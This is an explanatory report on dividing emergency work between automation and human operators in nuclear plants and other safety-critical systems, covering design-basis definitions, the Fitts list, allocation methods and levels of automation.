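# Dividing emergency work between automation and people in safety-critical systems

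## The question and the argument for dividing the work

Function allocation is the part of engineering design that decides whether a person, a machine, a physical property of the system, or some combination of these performs each of the system's functions. In reactors, aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people, the hardest allocations concern emergencies. A machine can act within seconds and in the same way every time, but it does only what its designers prepared it to do. A person is slower and makes more slips, but can improvise. A common answer is therefore to assign automation the emergencies that the designers provided for and leave the rest to people. Nuclear engineers have written the most explicit rules on function allocation and supplied much of the vocabulary.

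### A storm at a reactor in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long line of severe thunderstorms, hit the Duane Arnold nuclear power plant in Iowa, whose single reactor was running at 82 per cent power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analysed the event in *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds* (2021). Its timeline starts at 11:38, when a weather watch led plant staff to stop moving fuel and begin hourly checks of the two emergency diesel generators.

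At 12:35 a disturbance on the grid started both diesels automatically. They ran without load because the grid was still supplying the plant. Fourteen minutes later the plant lost all outside power, and the control rods automatically went into the core and stopped the chain reaction, shutting down the reactor. The diesels connected automatically to the circuits that feed the safety equipment.

Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the reactor still needed water. The plant's event notice, which a blog reposted as *Derecho at Duane Arnold Damaged to All Lines Going Into Plant...LOOP* (2020), records that two injection systems started and fed the reactor automatically. Relief valves released steam into a large pool of water.

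The operators' part lasted about a day. They routed steam to the condenser, which spared the relief valves. When a cooling pump for the spent fuel pool tripped, they started the other one. At 22:30 the plant switched to its long-term shutdown cooling system. Ten minutes later the operators bypassed a strainer that storm debris had clogged in the cooling water supply for one of the diesels. An alarm had come up in the control room, and they followed a station procedure, according to the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power Due to Derecho* (2021). The reactor reached cold shutdown at 02:30. About 25 hours after the blackout, the operators had restored outside power to the safety circuits.

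Nobody was hurt, but the NRC put the probability that such an event would end in core damage at 8×10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250. The estimate would have been roughly ten times higher without the plant's portable pumps and generators, which operators would have to haul into place and connect by hand. The plant's staff discussed moving that equipment into position after the storm but decided to leave it where it was.

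### Functions, and what can perform them

A safety function is something that must happen to prevent harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that publishes reactor safety standards, lists three fundamental ones in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024): controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. At Duane Arnold, the control rods controlled the reaction, and pumps, valves and people removed the heat over many hours. The storm affected confinement by tearing a small hole in the wall of the reactor building, but the plant's operator judged that the building could still have confined radioactive material.

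In IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), automation includes processing information to support an operator's decision, so the strainer alarm counts. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, splits a task into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The degree of automation is how much of those four steps the machine does. It did all four in the automatic shutdown, but only the first and perhaps some of the second with the strainer.

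Physical processes can perform functions too. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review by NRC staff, gives the example of a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of clean water through thin tube walls. Automation shuts the reactor down, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows procedures to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries heat away from the fuel without anyone controlling it, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. A tube burst at the Ginna plant in New York in January 1982. Falling pressure triggered an automatic shutdown and automatic water injection. According to an NRC account, a relief valve then stuck open after use, which left the crew with a second problem.

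To choose among these candidates, Dickerson starts with two questions in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a presentation on the NRC's review: does safety require complete automation, and is complete automation achievable? If the answer to both is yes, there is no work to divide. According to the review, that is rare. In every other case, designers need a principle for dividing the work. The oldest is the Fitts list, a 1951 inventory of what people and machines each do better.

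Nuclear designers also arrange protection in successive levels, as independent of one another as practicable, so that when one fails the next takes over. They call this defence in depth. The IAEA describes five levels, though regulators disagree about how to number the middle ones.

| Level | Purpose | Equipment | Procedures and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Robust design, normal control and monitoring systems | Operating limits, normal procedures |
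| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Limitation and protection systems | Abnormal or emergency procedures |
| 3a | Control accidents inside the design basis | Safety systems | Emergency procedures |
| 3b | Prevent core melting in worse accidents that the designers still considered | Additional safety features | Emergency procedures |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of core melting | Features for a melted core | Technical support centre, severe accident guidelines |
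| 5 | Limit the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response facilities | On-site and off-site emergency plans |

Every row has entries in both of the last two columns. Defence in depth requires another layer behind the one that fails, but deciding how much of the work in any layer belongs to people takes a separate argument.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses its state, decides and acts. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for their approval before each action. For example, a computerised procedure might read the instruments, work out the next step and wait for the operator to agree. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. Many of a reactor's automatic controls for pressure or flow work this way, and operators can switch them to manual. A person is out of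 the loop when the machine acts with neither approval nor effective supervision. Reactor shutdown is the standard case. The IAEA gives it as an example of a function that designers cannot put under the operator's control, and at the Swedish plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, operators could not intervene in most safety features.

Human factors specialists use two terms that nearly match the first two arrangements. Under "management by consent", the automation proceeds only if a person approves, and under "management by exception", it proceeds unless a person objects. Dickerson lists both among the most common strategies for keeping people involved.

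Much of this literature uses "in the loop" to describe what a person knows, not what they are allowed to do. An operator who is formally "on the loop", with full authority to override a system, is therefore still "out of the loop" if they have no clear picture of what it is doing.

### The argument

A system's design basis is the set of conditions and accidents that engineers design it to withstand and show that it can. A planned emergency is an event within the design basis, for which engineers have worked out the response in advance. A beyond-design-basis event is one that the designers left out because they considered it too rare or that nobody thought of.

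Premise 1: Designers and operators can tell planned emergencies apart from beyond-design-basis events.

Premise 2: In planned emergencies, automation is more reliable than people.

Premise 3: In beyond-design-basis events, people cope better than automation.

Premise 4: Control can pass to a person in time, and that person is still able to act.

Conclusion: Automate the response to planned emergencies, and keep people for beyond-design-basis events.

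Most of the argument for dividing the work appears in the 1992 IAEA document, which experts from eight countries prepared. They reasoned that designers can automate where they know precisely how the plant behaves, but that this knowledge may be unreliable in severe accidents, which makes human flexibility indispensable. They expected the operator to become "an innovator to manage the unexpected". Design requirements now include a version of this division. According to Lackman and Söderlund's summary of the IAEA's later rules, automatic safety systems must handle foreseen scenarios alone at first, which gives operators about 30 minutes to understand the situation before they act. Lackman and Söderlund also write that the plant depends on its people during events outside the scope of the automation.

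The 1992 group was more careful about premise 4. It advised designers to avoid relying on operators to step in when automation fails, and to make systems fail gradually so that nobody has to take over suddenly in an area where they have little practice. The document therefore supports the division of labour but also warns about it.

### What each premise would need

Premise 1 requires two separate things. Designers must be able to draw a boundary in advance, usually from estimates of how likely and how severe each event is. Then, during the event, a crew or a computer must recognise which side of the boundary the plant is on and notice if it crosses over. Duane Arnold began as a loss of outside power, which the plant was built to handle. The NRC estimated that in the most likely path from there to core damage, both diesels fail, both high-pressure injection systems fail, and the operators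 cannot restore power within 30 minutes. Each step on that path is a recognisable equipment failure, yet the emergency at the end is very different from the one at the beginning. "Provided for" can also mean several things. The station had a procedure for bypassing the strainer, but the NRC's standard risk model of the plant did not include that action until the analysts added it.

A fair test of premise 2 should compare the chance that the whole automatic chain fails, including sensors, power supply, software and maintenance, with the chance that a trained crew fails at the same task in the same time. It should also count the times automation does something harmful that nobody asked for. Duplicate equipment helps only to the extent that the duplicates fail independently, and one shared cause can disable several at once. The Iowa storm pushed debris into both strainers. The second never clogged,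 but the pressure difference across it reached 11 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 15.

Premise 3 requires only that people handle unplanned events better than the available machines do, not that they handle them well. The IAEA group argued that people recognise patterns, decide on incomplete information and catch their own mistakes, whereas an automatic system whose designers assumed something false may perform badly and cannot readily change. The group added that these human abilities become unreliable when operators are overloaded or the displays are poor, and that correcting errors takes time. The premise may also become false as machines improve. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* notes that some machines now match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

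Premise 4 combines time, information, working controls and skill. The time available varies widely. For one group of hypothetical accidents at Duane Arnold, the NRC calculated that one relief valve stuck open would lead to core damage in four to six hours, and two in about 90 minutes. Skill poses a different problem, because acting on the argument's conclusion may erode it. If automation handles every planned emergency, operators get little practice at handling any, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

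Premises 3 and 4 have to hold together, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a crew that is fully in charge would control a fraction *s* of unplanned events, that the handover succeeds in a fraction *h* of them, and that a failed handover loses the plant. People then save the plant in a fraction *h* × *s* of these events. If automation alone would save it in a fraction *a*, keeping people for the unplanned events is better only when *h* × *s* is greater than *a*. With invented figures of 0.6 for *s* and 0.5 for *h*, people save the plant in 30 per cent of events. Automation that saved it in 35 per cent would be the better choice, even though the crew is much more capable once it has control.

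### Two rival conclusions

Some designers reject this division and hold that people and machines should share control throughout every emergency, whether or not it was planned for. The machine might gather readings and carry out steps while the operator decides, or tasks might move back and forth as the workload changes. This view has wide support among researchers. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* reviews 123 sources and reports that all 111 that discuss how to keep people in the loop favour shifting tasks during operation over fixing them in advance. Sharing needs no sharp boundary between kinds of emergency, and it avoids handing control to an unprepared operator because the operator stays involved throughout. But Dickerson points out that monitoring a capable machine and communicating with it is itself work, and that operators who distrust it may take manual control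 at a bad moment.

The other rival view is that the design should need no human action at all. The IAEA group already wanted designers to let natural phenomena stabilise the plant first, before assigning any work to people or machines. Many advanced reactor designs may go further and reach adequate safety margins without relying on operators. They would do so through simpler layouts, materials that slow the reaction as they heat up, and passive safety features, which work by gravity, natural circulation or pressure difference. People would still build and maintain such a plant, and a valve left in the wrong position can prevent natural circulation. Supporters of this approach don't need premise 4, since no one has to take over, but they have to explain what would happen in an event their calculations left out.

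## Where the design basis ends

Premise 1 is that designers and operators can tell planned emergencies apart from beyond-design-basis events. This is easier for designers, because they can spend years defining the boundary and a regulator checks their work. But they define it mainly to decide how strong and reliable each piece of equipment must be, not who should act in an emergency.

### How engineers draw the line

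Engineers begin with a list of postulated initiating events. An initiating event is the first thing to go wrong, such as a pump stopping, a pipe breaking or the grid failing. "Postulated" means that engineers assume the event happens and work out what follows. For large US reactors, the list has traditionally come from Chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC reviewers use. Jacqueline Tulip of the NRC explained to the agency's safety advisers in July 2026 that the events on the list were chosen using judgement and operating experience, not a numerical threshold (transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, NRC, 2026).

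For each event on the list, engineers calculate how the plant would respond under deliberately unfavourable assumptions. They generally count only on safety-related equipment, which manufacturers build and test to special quality rules. They also apply the single-failure criterion, which requires the safety systems to do their job even if one of their components fails in addition to the initiating event. Engineers assume whichever single failure would do the most harm. At a plant with two emergency diesel generators, like Duane Arnold, the criterion covers the loss of one generator but not both.

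The calculated results must then stay within set limits. For a burst coolant pipe, US rules require engineers to consider breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit. The metal cladding around the fuel may not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of its thickness at any point. The design basis marks how far safety has been demonstrated. Pessimistic assumptions and cautious limits usually leave a safety margin between that boundary and the point where damage starts, so a plant may well survive a somewhat worse event.

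None of this requires estimating how often an event will occur. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls such regulation deterministic, and contrasts it with risk-informed regulation, which weighs probability as well as consequences. One risk-informed method that the NRC accepts for advanced reactors sorts event sequences by frequency, where a sequence is the initiating event plus everything that fails afterwards. Engineers expect sequences more frequent than 1 in 100 per year to happen during a plant's life. Sequences between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per year are design basis events, and those between 1 in 10,000 and 5 in 10 million per year are beyond-design-basis events.

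### The definitions proposed in July 2026

The NRC's main reactor regulations use the term "design basis event" to determine which equipment counts as safety-related, but don't define it for that purpose. They have never defined "beyond design basis event". *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule the NRC issued on 1 July 2026, would define both terms.

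A design basis event would be an initiating event whose frequency is at or above a "determinate, data-backed threshold" that the NRC accepts. A beyond design basis event would be an initiating event whose frequency is below that threshold but at or above a second threshold for credibility. The term would also cover any other event that a regulation specifically requires a plant to consider. The threshold values are in a draft guide, DG-1454, rather than in the rule, so that applicants can argue for different ones.

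| Frequency of the initiating event | Category | How engineers would analyse it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 a year | Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000 a year | Beyond design basis event | Realistic conditions and best estimates |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | None | No regulatory treatment |

The draft guide also has criteria that don't depend on these numbers. Under these criteria, any single operator input or control system failure is a design basis event if it could upset the plant and lead to an undesirable state.

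The NRC gives several reasons for the change. A May 2025 executive order directed it to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and the Chapter 15 list fits some new reactor designs badly. The agency also wanted a category for events such as station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power) and failure to scram (the control rods not shutting the reactor down when they should). It had regulated both after studies and experience showed that they mattered. It first considered treating them as design basis events but concluded that plants could deal with them adequately under less strict rules.

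The definitions are not yet in force. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, a news item reposted on a nuclear workers' forum by Marlin (2026), gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments and December as the expected date of the final rule. The definitions would bind applicants who file 180 days or more after the rule takes effect. Existing plants could choose to adopt them.

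For existing plants that did so, some events would leave the design basis and others would enter it. Kevin Coyne of the NRC told the advisers that most events on the Chapter 15 list would stay in the design basis, but that the ejection of a control rod would probably drop out. The loss of one of the electrical circuits that feed safety equipment would probably be added, because operating data put its frequency at about 1 in 1,000 a year. Another part of the proposal would let plants reclassify the largest pipe breaks as beyond-design-basis accidents. For many existing pressurised-water reactors, the dividing line would be the size of the largest pipe outside the main coolant loops.

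Sorting by initiating event also gives different answers from sorting by sequence. Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 30 years, and both its diesels then fail in one of every 1,000 losses. The initiating event, losing the grid, is far more frequent than the NRC's threshold, so it belongs to the design basis. The full sequence happens once in 30,000 years, so the older method puts it outside the design basis. The NRC chose initiating events because data on them are easier to get, and because estimating how often sequences occur usually takes a full risk assessment, which these regulations do not otherwise require.

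For dividing work between people and machines, the most important consequence is that an event beyond the design basis may still have a planned response. Failure to scram is outside the design basis, but since the 1980s the NRC has required pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment that responds to it by automatically starting the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stopping the turbine. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* proposes formally recognising such middle cases with an "extended-design-basis" category for the more frequent accidents beyond the traditional boundary. These events fit neither of the two categories in the argument for dividing the work.

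### Four ways past the boundary

An NRC task force that reviewed US plants after the Fukushima accident attributed beyond-design-basis events to external challenges or multiple failures. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012) quotes the passage in discussing the limits of design-basis planning. A finer distinction is more useful for dividing work between automation and people, because the automation's condition differs in each of the following four cases.

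An event may lie outside the design basis because engineers foresaw it but judged it too rare to include. Control rod ejection will be one such event if it is dropped from the design basis. In that accident, pressure inside the reactor throws a rod out of the core and the chain reaction surges. The surge ends within a fraction of a second because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons. No operator could react in that time, whether the accident's yearly probability is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000, so rarity alone is a poor reason to assign an event to a person. Engineers can also design a physical or automatic response to a foreseen event if they think one worthwhile.

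A foreseen event may still turn out more severe than engineers assumed. *Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, a page by the engineering firm Becht, gives the example of an earthquake that is larger than the design earthquake or shakes the ground at different frequencies. Such hazards have no convenient maximum, so engineers have to pick a size to build for. Legal Planet's commentary compares this with levees built for a "100-year storm". Such a storm has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, or about 26 per cent over 30 years, but many people wrongly take the term to mean a century of safety.

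On 23 August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder, at some frequencies, than its design assumed. Both reactors shut down automatically, the plant lost outside power and its diesel generators started. Inspectors found no significant damage. The conditions went beyond what the automation's designers had assumed, but its planned response was still the right one. Automation works less well when the hazard reaches the equipment, as the tsunami did at Fukushima the same year.

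The third case is a combination of familiar failures that nobody had considered together. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the normal supply of water to the steam generators failed, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve stuck open. Engineers knew each of these things could happen. But a plant with 100 components that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, and the single-failure criterion does not require engineers to analyze them. In such an event, automation may still do each of its tasks correctly, as when it shut down the reactor at Three Mile Island, even though no designer has checked whether those tasks together produce a safe response.

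Finally, the automation itself may fail. In January 2012 an insulator broke at the Byron plant in Illinois and disconnected one of the three phases of the plant's outside power supply. Protective relays should have cut off the faulty supply so that the diesel generators could take over. But the relays were wired to act only if two voltage measurements were low, and one stayed normal because it came from the intact phases. The operators had to disconnect the supply by hand. Every relay worked as designed, and the mistake was in the logic they shared, so this was not the kind of single control-system failure that the NRC's draft guide would count as a design basis event.

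This last case gives the strongest reason to keep a person available. It is also the hardest to classify as inside or outside the design basis, because the external event may be ordinary. Every nuclear plant, for example, plans for the loss of a power line.

### Adding up what was left out

A low threshold for each event does not guarantee that all the excluded events together are rare. Suppose that engineers exclude 500 sequences from one reactor's design basis, each with an estimated frequency of 2 in 10 million a year. That is five times rarer than the lower threshold in the NRC's draft guide. Together they come to

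500 × 0.0000002 = 0.0001 a year,

or 1 in 10,000. Across 440 similar reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide, the total is 0.044 a year, or about one event every 23 years. The chance of at least one in any given decade is about 36 per cent. These events are exclusions from the design basis and would not necessarily melt a core.

The sum assumes that the sequences do not overlap. If the list describes every possible event twice under different names, the true total is half as large, and the interval grows to about 45 years. The sum also assumes that the estimates are correct, and overestimates do not cancel out underestimates. If 10 of the 500 sequences are 100 times more frequent than estimated, the total triples and an event would be expected somewhere in the world about every eight years, whereas if 10 are 100 times rarer, the total falls by only 2 per cent. A few badly underestimated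 sequences can therefore contribute more to the total than all the others combined. Sequences that nobody thought of would also add to it.

Operating experience cannot determine the smallest of these numbers. An event at the NRC's lower threshold occurs on average once in a million reactor-years, and the world's 440 reactors would need about 2,300 years to accumulate that much operation. Even "data-backed" estimates at that level have to rest on models and on data about individual parts.

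Whether an event counts as a design basis event also depends on how engineers group events. Twenty possible pipe breaks, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, all fall below the threshold. Grouped as a single event, "a pipe breaks", they have a combined frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is above it. The draft guide therefore covers how to group initiating events as well as how to count them. Regulators have other protections. Risk assessments add the frequencies of accident sequences into an overall frequency of core damage, and the NRC describes defence in depth, including safety margins, as its way of allowing for uncertainty.

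### Aircraft and automated cars

Aircraft regulators also had to account for small risks adding up, and they built this into their target. In the United States and Europe, manufacturers of large aeroplanes must show that any system failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They must also show that no single failure could cause such a loss. Regulators derived the 1-in-a-billion figure from past experience, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth due to aircraft systems. They wanted systems in new designs to cause no more than that tenth, or one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

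An aircraft flying nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of a failure of that frequency, which lies between the NRC's two thresholds. The comparison is loose because the aviation target applies to failures that end in catastrophe, while the NRC's thresholds apply to the first thing that goes wrong. The aviation total also depends on a complete list of catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 of them could meet the target for each one and still exceed the allowed total tenfold.

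Developers of automated driving use a different kind of boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which they designed a system to work. These can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, Germany first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A car can use its map and sensors to check most of the conditions that define its domain, and prompt the driver to take over before it leaves, whereas a reactor's instruments cannot measure how rare an event is.

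An operational design domain describes the surroundings, not everything that can happen in them. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. It was on streets and in conditions it was meant to handle, so a system that checked only its operational design domain would have found nothing wrong.

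### What a crew can see

Reactor operators see pressures, temperatures, water levels and the positions of valves and breakers, so they can tell that they have crossed the boundary only if someone has translated it into such readings. This is easy for some events. In a station blackout, operators can see that the safety circuits have no power, and if the control rods fail to go in, neutron detectors show that the chain reaction is continuing. Operators can recognise either event without knowing its frequency.

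At North Anna, the owner took three days to report that the earthquake might have exceeded the design, and engineers confirmed it only by analysing the recorded ground motion. The operators had planned for the shutdown and loss of outside power that they faced, and knowing that the earthquake had exceeded the design would have changed little in the first hour. At Byron, the departure from the design mattered at once because the safety equipment was running on a faulty power supply that the automation treated as sound. The crew took about eight minutes to work out what was wrong and disconnect the supply.

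A label based on the initiating event also stays the same as conditions get worse. A storm that cuts off the grid begins as a design basis event, and under the proposed definitions it keeps that name through every later failure unless the plant reaches a state with its own name in the regulations, such as station blackout. A crew that knew the official category would therefore know how the emergency started but not necessarily how severe it had become.

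So premise 1 is true mainly of events that someone has already studied closely enough to name and to link to particular readings. Designers could often have automated a response to those events as well. The argument is for relying on people in events that nobody has studied, but in those events the crew may have no reading that shows the plan no longer applies.

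## Methods for assigning functions to people and machines

Engineers divide emergency work one function at a time, deciding whether a person or a machine should perform each task, such as stopping a pump or diagnosing a leak. They rarely divide it by sorting events into planned and unplanned. The best-known guide to these decisions comes from a study of air traffic control and includes the idea that people are better than machines at work that requires improvisation.

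### The Fitts list

In 1951 the US National Research Council published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues on how to improve the system that guided aircraft and plan the research it would need. The report listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day, and five that machines did better. The two entries in bold are the ones that support keeping people for unforeseen emergencies.

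| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| **Improvising and using flexible procedures** | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
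| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| **Exercising judgement** | |

Parts of the list are out of date. The 1951 list assigned long-term storage to people, but a typical later version that the IAEA group printed in 1992 listed machines as having "infinite" memory. The 1992 version still assigned complex pattern recognition to people, because newer techniques for it were unproven. Another entry, which matters in accidents, was that people get worse gradually under strain, while a machine without backups tends to fail suddenly.

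Fitts and his colleagues advised caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic equipment and take over when it breaks down. Their list supports premise 3, but they already had doubts about premise 4.

### Two objections and a defence

In *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963), Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that an engineer can compare them only by describing what both do in the same terms, such as speed, accuracy or force. But once a human task has been described that exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. The comparison therefore tends to favour the machine, and a designer who followed it consistently would end up with no people in the system. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, and that a good design relies on machines for consistency and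 on people for flexibility, so that each makes up for what the other lacks.

This partly supports the argument for dividing the work, since it gives people the tasks that need flexibility. But it also makes premise 3 hard to test. If an engineer can specify part of improvisation well enough to score a crew and a machine on it, the engineer can probably automate that part too. There is no common scale for comparing crews and machines on the remaining parts.

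Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that automation changes the human task instead of replacing part of it. The title mocks the formula "men are better at, machines are better at". Designers who use lists based on this formula assume that they can give part of a job to a machine and leave the rest as it was. But if a computer chooses the next step in an emergency procedure, the operator no longer has to find the step and instead has to judge whether the computer chose correctly and notice if it is relying on a bad reading. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation would work together, rather than which of them should get each task.

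If they are right, designers cannot measure a crew's abilities once and then automate around them. The earlier calculation that combined premises 3 and 4 treated *s*, the fraction of unplanned events that a crew in full control would handle, as fixed, but *s* would depend on what the designers had automated.

Other critics worry about the list's effects in practice. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, describes a "leftover problem" in which designers automate whatever is technically feasible and leave the rest to people, whether or not the remaining tasks make a sensible job. He still regards the list as a useful starting point.

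de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, tried to explain why it survived so much criticism. They judged it as a scientific theory, using six criteria from the philosophy of science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They found that it met all six, and concluded that it is a good approximation of the main regularity in automation, which is roughly that machines take over a function once they do it better than people. Researchers still put the idea to the test. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, studied how a person and a robot should divide a physical task that involves controlling both position and force.

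de Winter and Dodou's defence is convincing for the history of an industry over decades. It helps less with a single valve in a single accident, where a designer needs to know how well this crew and this machine would perform and what happens if either fails.

### The nuclear procedure

In 1983 Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, usually known as NUREG/CR-3331, which gave the NRC an orderly method for making such decisions. The 1992 IAEA group based its own document on this method but doubted that a design team could follow it, because applying every stage to every function of a new plant would take so much engineering effort. The NRC's current guide, NUREG-0711, is for staff who review an applicant's human factors work. Its third revision dates from 2012, but its guidance on function allocation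 is based mainly on research from the early 1980s.

In all three documents, designers start by breaking broad goals into smaller functions. "Remove heat from the fuel" might become "supply water to the steam generators", and then "start the auxiliary feedwater pump". They then have to answer four questions about who or what will do the work.

These methods first determine whether any function must be automatic. The IAEA group required automation for any function that exceeds what people can do, and listed warning signs: the function involves large amounts of data; must be fast, highly accurate or exactly repeatable; takes place somewhere dangerous; or leaves no chance to correct a mistake or survive its consequences. Reactor protection shows several of these signs.

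Next, designers ask whether automation is feasible. Dickerson sets out how the answers combine. If safety requires complete automation but engineers can't achieve it, they automate everything they can and people do the rest. If safety doesn't require complete automation, designers first identify the functions people must perform. They can then automate all the others, only those that machines do best, or none.

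Automating a function requires suitable technology and a detailed specification of what the machine should do and when. The IAEA group warned that people sometimes get a function only because nobody has written such a specification. Feasibility also depends on cost and on how hard it is to prove that complex software is safe. According to Kovesdi, owners of existing plants mostly have to choose among commercial control systems that they can configure in only a few ways, so the available products determine some allocations in advance.

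The third question is whether people or machines should perform the remaining functions. Harold Price, who co-wrote the 1983 method, published a chart for this decision in *The Allocation of Functions in Systems* (1985). It rates how well people would perform a function on one axis and how well a machine would on the other. If only one would be satisfactory, designers assign the function to that one. If neither would be, they have to rethink the function. If both would be satisfactory but one is clearly better, they prefer the better one. If the two are close, they can decide on other grounds, such as cost or the quality of people's jobs.

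At this stage, the IAEA group sorted functions into three categories: those better automated, such as long, monotonous tasks; those people should do, such as tasks that need flexibility or inference; and those that people and machines should share. The group also divided human work into "hard manual" and "soft manual" control. In hard manual control, an operator follows a fixed procedure step by step, which the group compared to automation with a person as one of the components. Soft manual control covers planning, diagnosis and devising new strategies. The group wanted designers to find the hard manual tasks and automate them where appropriate. Many responses to planned emergencies are hard manual tasks, because their steps are already written down.

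Finally, designers check whether the tasks left to people make a workable job. The IAEA group wanted each operator to be able to handle all their assigned tasks in the worst circumstances, without having so little to do the rest of the time that they grew bored and inattentive. Designers can adjust a machine's capacity slightly, but they can change staffing only by whole operators. They can check the timing with mock-ups and, for large projects, a full control-room simulator. If the job fails the check, they change the allocation.

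The nuclear documents differ in how they treat operators as a backup for failed automation. The IAEA group advised against relying on operators when automation fails, reasoning that designers mostly automate a task because it is beyond human capacity. NUREG-0711 requires applicants to consider operators' responsibility to monitor automatic functions and take manual control if those functions fail. The two positions are compatible if designers prepare for possible takeover but don't use it to justify weaker automation.

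It is hard to know how well these methods work. Kovesdi found very few published cases of anyone using a method like the 1983 one on a real plant. Before the firm behind the 1983 method developed it, the firm looked at recent US defence projects, where official rules required a function allocation step. It found none in which the designers had allocated functions systematically across the whole system.

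### The British version

The UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), adopts the IAEA's four categories but is more sceptical of designers' reasons. In *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), ONR tells inspectors to challenge any process that relies only on a short list of what people and technology are each best at. ONR wants designers to choose their criteria before allocating anything, so that they can't pick criteria to justify a decision they have already made.

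The British rules also start from a preference for minimising dependence on human action to keep a plant safe or return it to a safe state. For fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and need no human intervention. Operators with procedures may handle slower or less demanding requirements. ONR looks to legal requirements, codes and standards to identify what must be automatic, whereas the IAEA group asked whether a function exceeds human ability.

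Unlike most nuclear guidance, the British guide applies the same analysis to security. Considering safety and security functions together can reveal conflicts that analysing either alone would miss. For example, an automatic lock that protects a vital area against intruders may delay an operator who has to enter quickly during an accident to perform a safety function by hand.

ONR also lists forms of bias for inspectors to look for. Designers may assign a function a certain way because it is cheapest over the life of the plant, because a commercial product already does it that way, or because other industries do. They may also reason that if technology can't perform a function reliably, an operator must be able to. This inference is easy to make about unforeseen emergencies, but it is a poor argument for premise 3 because a task may be too hard for both people and machines.

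### Levels and stages of automation

Assigning a function to "the operator" or "the machine" leaves out the many ways the two can share it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked these arrangements on a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Later researchers usually give the scale in roughly this form.

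| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
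| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

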